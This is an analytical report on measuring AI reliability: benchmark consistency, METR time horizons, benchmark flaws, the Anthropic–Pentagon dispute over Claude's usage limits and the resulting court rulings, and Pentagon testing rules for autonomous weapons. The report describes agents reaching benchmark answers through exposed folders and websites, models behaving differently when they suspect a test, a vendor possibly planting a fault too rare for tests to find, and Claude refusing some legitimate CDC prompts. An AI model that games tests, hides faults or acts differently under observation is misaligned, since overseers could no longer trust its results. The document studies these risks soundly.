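*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test of consistency, a Google benchmark used on newer models. It has 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

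The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and each could solve every family of questions at least some of the time. But when Kelly and colleagues required success across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8 percent. The best of them reached 92.4 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the other models scored 80 percentage points lower on the stricter measure than on a single try.

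Much of the drop among the best models is expected, because small error rates add up over several answers. If four independent answers each have a 96 to 98 percent chance of being right, all four will be right 85 to 92 percent of the time. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the models have any special difficulty with consistency. Errors add up in the same way for users who rely on several answers.

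These figures are not error rates for simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for mistakes that would seem absurd to a person and kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This method is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how common they are. It may also favour models that were not among the five used for the selection. The weaknesses it found are still informative. Questions about what is in a picture accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on those questions than on text.

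### How long a task can be before models fail

The best-known measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, is the 50 percent time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a twelve-hour horizon therefore fails at half of the tasks that would take a person twelve hours.

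The required success rate makes a large difference. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5: a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. METR's original method assumes that success declines smoothly as tasks get longer, according to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(H / t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50 percent horizon, and b determines how quickly success declines. The two figures for GPT-5 give b ≈ 0.8. The same curve then puts its horizon at about four minutes for 95 percent success and 30 seconds for 99 percent.

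Those last two figures are extrapolations, and the curve probably has the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A measure built around 50 percent success is not designed to estimate where a model becomes 99 percent reliable.

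Long time horizons have become difficult to measure because the models have improved so much. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 50 percent horizon of about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take.

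The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double barely changed in any version of the analysis. The trend is therefore better established than the figure for any one model, but anyone deciding whether to use a model needs the figure for that model.

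By June 2026, METR's hardest tasks could no longer show the limits of the best models. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of them and could not put an upper bound on its capabilities, although the model still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful.

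### What can make a score misleading

The tasks in an AI evaluation may not represent the work a system will be used for. METR's original graph covers software engineering, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of all knowledge workers. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, is 41 percent mathematics. The Conversation (2026) concludes that its results are almost no help to a customer service worker choosing a model, and recommends that users write tests based on their own work. This is sensible, but a small firm will struggle to write enough tests to detect infrequent failures.

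The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong, in an audit that *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cites. *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that comparisons between models remain meaningful only if such errors are few and evenly spread. Even a few errors limit what a benchmark can show about failure rates. If 2 percent of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 98 percent, so the benchmark cannot show that any model fails less than once in 50 questions.

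The airline tasks in τ-bench had the same problem on a larger scale. Other researchers had found faults in 24 of the original 50, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the corrected set, the models were more accurate and also seemed less overconfident, because the faulty key had marked correct answers wrong even when the models were sure of them.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes benchmarks that were cleaned up so that a reliable model should score 100 percent. Six cover mathematics, from single operations to high-school problems, and show how difficult the problems can get before a model starts to make mistakes. But by the zero-failure bound, even a perfect score on 300 questions rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent.

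**Contamination.** A model may have seen the answers during training or may find them during the test. The Princeton team checked the software it used to run GAIA and found the answers in a folder that the agents could open. File paths also contained the benchmark's name, and agents had in many cases gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team closed these routes before publishing its final results. Google has released only about a fifth of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which should make it harder for developers to train on the rest, even by accident. Models also often identify a situation as a possible test, so they may behave differently in use.

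GPT-5.5's score of 79.5 percent on 26 airline tasks has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way when treated as an estimate for similar tasks. Running each task more often would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were included. The charts in the Princeton paper have error bars, but the tracker's ranking does not. Its top six agents are within 0.03 of each other, so their order could easily change with a different set of tasks.

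**The software around the model.** A benchmark score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on one benchmark after the researchers changed the scaffold and corrected a few grading errors. They then declared the benchmark solved. A customer who puts the same model into different software could get much better or much worse results.

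A vendor can make its model look better than a rival by publishing only the benchmarks on which it leads. If two models are equally good, chance alone will put each ahead on about ten of twenty benchmarks, and either vendor can publish its ten without reporting a false number. Outside evaluators do not fully solve this problem if the vendor supplies their evidence. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment but could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account.

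### What an airline could conclude

An airline that wanted an agent for refunds could use the Princeton results to choose GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.2, since the newer model was much more accurate on the same tasks in the same software. The airline could also expect a success rate of roughly 80 percent if its customers, rules and software resembled those in the test. It would know to check the amounts, because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. If an employee approved every refund, this evidence might be enough to start a trial. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is not acceptable working on its own.

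The airline could not learn from the results how often the agent would make a ruinous mistake, such as refunding every passenger on a cancelled route twice. If the agent made no such mistake in five runs of each of 26 tasks, the airline could only rule out a rate above about 2 percent, and only if repeated runs of the same task counted as independent. The agent would need new tests before a hotel chain could rely on it, or before the same airline could rely on it with a new booking system.

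They would be least useful against fraud, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded adversarial attacks from their study. Some of the τ-bench rules do concern customers who try to talk the agent into breaking policy.

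## Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, because Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In such warfare, Claude might identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch a weapon by itself. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for these weapons, and the Pentagon replied that this was not for a vendor to decide. Two courts have ruled on what the Pentagon did next, but neither based its ruling on whether Claude was reliable enough.

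### From the contract to the ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts, most of which are undisputed. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited the two contested uses. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security problem at the time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

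That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy in a memorandum telling officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After that, a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to the policy.

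A military operation abroad also strained relations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court file said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode created doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Lin noted that the file does not show whether the Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or its morality. Nobody disputes that Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

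On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implies that it is too important to do without.

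Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the order to contractors. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of it, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

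### Who tested Claude, and why the limit was contractual

The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude tested each new model before the military used it. They checked its security, gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with those of people and with baseline results. Anthropic responded to questions and requests but did not run or supervise these evaluations. The Pentagon decided when a model went into use. This description comes from an Anthropic executive, but the government did not contest it and relied on it in its own arguments.

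Lin's order gives no scores from those tests. It also mentions no test of Claude in an autonomous weapon, a use the terms prohibited.

Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not enforce its terms by technical means. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, a monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The company also cannot read military prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The ban on autonomous weapons therefore relied on the Pentagon's promise to comply. If the Pentagon had broken that promise, Anthropic would probably have had to learn of it from someone else.

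Training can limit a model differently, because the model may refuse a request without anyone at the company knowing. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The episode still mattered later because it showed that a restriction built into the model can interfere with legitimate government work.

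### Anthropic's argument about weapons

Anthropic first argued that language models, including its own, sometimes make mistaken judgements or act against the aims of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The Princeton tests of AI agents support the general point, but results on airline bookings don't show how often Claude would mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

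Anthropic then pointed out that a mistake could do grave harm. Under the cost rule, that calls for a very low failure rate. The weakness in this argument is that soldiers make mistakes too. If they misidentify targets more often than Claude would, or react too slowly to stop an attack, keeping Claude out also leads to deaths. Lin's order contains no figure for how often soldiers make such mistakes.

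The remaining premise was that the vendor knows its own product best. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their edge cases and failure modes. He said Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. His claim is fair for the models' general weaknesses, since Anthropic trained and tested them at length, but weaker for any particular weapon. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and would have known less than the Pentagon about the sensors, the terrain and what an enemy might do to deceive the system.

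Even if all of this is right, it shows only that Claude should not run such a weapon yet, not that Anthropic should be the one to forbid it. The company could have given the Pentagon its test results and left the decision to them. To justify the ban itself, Anthropic also appealed to its values, a reason that would hold whatever the tests showed. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

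Anthropic's usage policy describes prohibited uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", which suggests that Claude might one day be ready. But in Lin's account of the evidence, neither side gave a measured error rate for Claude in autonomous weapons or surveillance, and they did not agree on a test to decide whether Claude was ready or on a failure rate at which Anthropic would have lifted the ban.

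Anthropic and the Pentagon could have tried to settle the question of reliability with a test. Suppose both had accepted a limit of one wrongly chosen target in 1,000 decisions. By the zero-failure bound, 2,995 realistic and independent trials without such a mistake would have shown with 95 percent confidence that Claude met the limit. The trials would not have covered every trick an enemy might try, but an offer to run them would have shown whether the two sides disagreed about Claude's reliability or only about who should decide. If Anthropic had refused to accept any result, or the Pentagon had refused to be bound by a bad one, the argument about reliability would have looked like a pretext.

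### Surveillance is a different argument

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would mostly apply even to a model that made no mistakes. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A model that combined location records, purchases and messages without error would make this problem worse, because it would compile accurate files on more people. Better test results would therefore not resolve the objection.

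One of Anthropic's concerns was reliability. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Testers could measure this by giving the model searches of limited scope and counting how often it exceeded that scope. But passing this test would not address the main objection.

The "any lawful use" clause also works differently for weapons and surveillance. A weapon can be lawful and still fail too often, so a promise to obey the law doesn't directly address concerns about failure. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that the law itself permits too much. Congress would usually change an outdated law, and critics can reasonably ask why one company should fill the gap through its terms of service. Anthropic's supporters can reply that Congress may take years, and that the company was declining to take part in the meantime, not making law for anyone else.

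### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argued that officials who answer to the president, and through the president to voters, should decide how the military fights. Amodei accepted much of this in public, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The two sides disagreed over whether a company's limit on the use of its own product counts as such a decision. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, says it does once the product is embedded in military systems. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may reserve "a private veto over lawful operations".

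The fear of a veto had some basis. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander with minutes to act might find this worse than a flat refusal, since nobody could plan without knowing Anthropic's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other say in operations.

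In the four-page memorandum that justified the designation, Michael went much further, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic could do neither with the way Claude Gov was set up, and by the summer the government had stopped defending the claim.

The government's lawyers then argued that a new version of Claude might contain a hidden change that the Pentagon's tests would miss. Lin answered that the government had given no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The worry has some basis, since a vendor that wanted to hide a fault would choose one too rare for random tests to find. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The risk was therefore a reason to exclude Anthropic in particular only if Anthropic was more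 likely than its rivals to plant a fault, and the Pentagon's evidence for that was that it had lost trust in the company.

This argument is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim to judge reliability for itself. If its tests could miss a planted fault, they could also miss a rare accidental one. At the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic's argument for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons is based on much the same unpredictability.

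### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly designated a company under the older one, Section 3252. Its only public use of the other, a 2018 law on supply-chain security, had been against Acronis AG in 2025.

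| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the risk consists of | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
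| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Was the notice adequate? | No | Yes, although it came after the exclusion |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not such an act. She also found that Hegseth had not given milder measures the consideration the law requires. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another vendor. Gellis and Masnick (2026), in *supply chain risk*, report that Lin annulled the Pentagon's action and permanently barred the government from enforcing it.

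She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude or accept Anthropic's limits, and she said it remained free to choose its vendors. When she wrote that Claude was no riskier than other models, she meant the risk of sabotage, which is separate from the risk that a model will choose the wrong target by mistake.

On 3 September, the government told the appeals court that its other designation was unaffected because the two designations were separate actions under separate laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In April, that court had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

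In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. They gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. These reasons concern reliability in one sense, because a model that refuses an order has failed from the customer's point of view. But the judges cited no refusal rate, and they were not assessing how often Claude makes mistakes when it carries out an order.

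The two judges read "manipulate" broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow. On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it to deny its use, however good its reasons. The judges answered the argument that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model by saying that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever, and that Anthropic shapes each new one. Bot Mutiny quotes them as saying that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

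The appeal judges also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252, so the two courts do not contradict each other on what counts as a supply-chain risk, but they do disagree about free speech. Lin relied on Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and rhetoric, and on Michael's claim in his own memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. The appeal judges relied on the order of events. They noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 and had still won a $200 million contract, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected a term that the department considered essential.

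Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal of the contract term, so the timing of the reaction on 27 February fits either explanation. The memorandum is better evidence, and it supports Lin's explanation, because Michael had no need to mention the press if only the contract mattered. However, the Pentagon kept negotiating in January after Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, which counts against Lin's explanation.

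Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop hostile actors who use deception, and the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She therefore did not need to decide the free-speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably a mistake, since she concluded the opposite.

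On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points, while the legislative record describes different threats. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force,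 despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### What rival vendors accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's order does not give the terms that OpenAI, Google or xAI accepted. Hegseth's memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so new agreements with all three should contain it, but they could also include other protections.

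In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor and wrote the memo on the day the government banned Anthropic, so the memo is weak evidence about whether the layer works. It also doesn't show whether the layer would stop Claude's replacement from running an autonomous weapon.

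If the layer is software that can block a request, OpenAI has in one respect kept more control than Anthropic had, because a contract clause cannot stop a model from answering. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate", a filter the vendor controls might also count as a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's case may differ because the Pentagon agreed to the filter, but the statute's definition does not mention the customer's consent.

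Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns is not evidence that their models are more reliable. A vendor might stay silent because its tests went well, because it ran none, or because it thinks the decision is the Pentagon's. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What each side stood to gain

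Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei's final refusal, so the company knew it was risking more than one contract. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her temporary order was protecting the company by then.

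The refusal also served Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded AI company, and publicly opposing the Pentagon advertised this to customers and recruits. Michael accused it of exploiting the negotiations for public relations. A death caused by Claude in an autonomous weapon could have put off its other customers. Anthropic therefore had reasons to call Claude unreliable regardless of its test results, though the concern may still have been sincere.

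The Pentagon had an administrative reason to insist on the same clause for every vendor. If each vendor kept its own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to check which model they could use for which task, and every concession would encourage the next vendor to ask for one. The Pentagon also had a political motive. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Amodei told staff that the company was out of favour for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. Amodei's account is self-interested, but Trump's remark gives it some support.

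The government's later conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage and easier to explain by a dispute over terms. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. An agency that expected a vendor to sabotage its software would be unlikely to install that vendor's newest model.

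### May a vendor refuse a use?

Outside groups mostly supported Anthropic in court. Its supporters in the appeal included the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired senior officers and a group of Catholic theologians, while AFPI filed the only brief for the government. CCIA, a technology trade association that also supported Anthropic, says the ruling weakens companies' freedom to set commercial terms and leaves contractors uncertain. Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow reading of the law. Some critics of the designation saw merit in the Pentagon's underlying worry. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, granted that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view, but found serious legal problems with how Hegseth and Trump responded.

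A vendor's power to block a use by refusing depends on what else the customer can buy. If several models are about equally good, the customer can switch with little loss, and the refusal only keeps the vendor out of work it dislikes. If one model is much better, or is already built into dozens of systems, the refusal may decide whether the military can do something at all. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which weakens the claim that Anthropic held a veto. Claude would still be difficult to replace in existing systems, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days for that.

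AFPI's distinction between declining business and reserving a veto is sensible, and it would be a strong argument against a vendor that announced new limits after the military had come to depend on its product. But both of Anthropic's limits were in its terms from the beginning, and Anthropic had been loosening the others. It was the Pentagon that wanted to change the terms. It was entitled to ask, and to take its business elsewhere when Anthropic refused. It is harder to say whether the Pentagon should also be able to stop its other contractors from using Claude in their military work. The Pentagon can argue that a model that refuses a task inside a contractor's product is just as disruptive as one it bought directly. The appeal judges agreed, and said Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

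The majority's ruling may discourage vendors from being candid about reliability. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat itself. Because the majority considers motive irrelevant, a vendor that forbids a use after poor test results is treated the same as one that objects on principle. Either may decide it is safer to drop the restriction and say nothing.

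A vendor could still report its failure rates and leave the decision to the Pentagon. The appeal judges tied the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, and their reasoning gives no basis for penalising a vendor for a warning. But a warning protects people only if somebody in the Pentagon has to act on it. For weapons, whether anybody has to depends on the military's own rules, chiefly its Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

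## Testing and approval of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense both buys the military's weapons and decides whether they are reliable enough to use. It tests and approves them itself, without an outside regulator. For autonomous weapons, it follows Directive 3000.09, a policy it first issued in 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, the directive bans no type of weapon, contrary to a number of news reports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the text doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It only requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding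 where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

### Which weapons the directive covers

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A drone that an operator sends to attack a particular radar is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few miles. If the operator instead tells it to search a valley and destroy any radar it finds, it is autonomous, because a general class of target does not count as a specific group.

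Some cases are hard to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose. The category also depends on how a military uses a weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still approved each attack. Changing such a procedure could therefore turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any change to the machine. The directive forbids commanders to make such a change without the approval that an autonomous weapon needs.

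The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion matters most for AI. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as something that flies or explodes, while the choice of target is moving into the software that combines sensor data and assigns weapons. It recommends including that software in the definition. Testing a missile would not reveal an error in the data used to choose its target. According to NOTUS, US forces recently struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

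Congress has ordered a separate assessment of the AI models that the Pentagon uses. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a study of the annual defence bill, the assessment framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. Congress set no performance thresholds. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool for a small headquarters staff might not be assessed.

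### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions. Operational testing checks whether it works for ordinary soldiers in realistic conditions, with somebody playing the enemy. A drone might recognise nearly every tank on a clear test range and then fail when tank crews hang nets over their vehicles, or when a tired operator misreads the screen.

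The directive requires both kinds of test for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and assume that the enemy will adapt. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Quick reprogramming is useful when an enemy changes its disguises every month, but it can introduce new faults.

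The directive requires retesting after a change to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers have to identify any new "operating state", such as a search mode, and test how the weapon behaves in it. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, for example from tracking to firing, the whole system may need another operational test. These rules suit conventional software, whose states engineers can list. But retraining a neural network can change which vehicles it classifies as tanks without adding a state. The directive still requires "appropriate" testing in that case, but does not specify how much testing is appropriate.

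Each military service runs its own operational tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee these tests, because the services had an interest in good results for weapons they wanted to buy. The director approves the test plans for the largest programmes and for others on an oversight list, and reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. By law, a major programme cannot enter full-rate production until Congress has the director's report. The law also keeps the manufacturer's employees out of the operational test, except in jobs they would do in combat. A bad report does not itself stop production, but it gives Congress and the secretary a reason to do so.

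Under the directive, DOT&E also oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons realistically and for collecting data once the weapons are in use. A drone may cost too little to count as a major programme, and the office then reviews its test plan only if the drone is on the oversight list.

### Two reviews by senior officials

Autonomous weapons need two approvals beyond those for ordinary weapons, one before formal development and another before they are made available for operational use (fielding). Three officials must agree each time.

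| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The weapon, training and procedures have been shown to allow for it |
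| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety features are in place, and somebody is monitoring changes in use, data and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability to a standard that fits the possible harm | Tests assess reliability under realistic conditions and show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

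DOT&E, the independent tester, has a representative on the working group that supports these three officials, but it does not vote. The officials can therefore approve a weapon that DOT&E thinks is unready.

The second review's wording on testing is also weaker than one might expect. Taken literally, it requires officials to confirm that the tests assessed reliability, but the only result they must confirm is that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough. Officials would presumably reject a weapon with terrible results, but the text does not specify which results are unacceptable.

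An approved weapon needs both reviews again if a new version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures. A drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert would probably need new reviews before it hunted them in a city. Monthly retraining is harder to judge, because small updates may add up to a substantial change over a year. A service that is unsure can ask the working group for advice.

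The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15, Breaking Defense reported. It added the working group and a flowchart, but Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change".

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, choosing objects rather than people as targets, while an operator supervises;
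- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as a jammer that disables drones.

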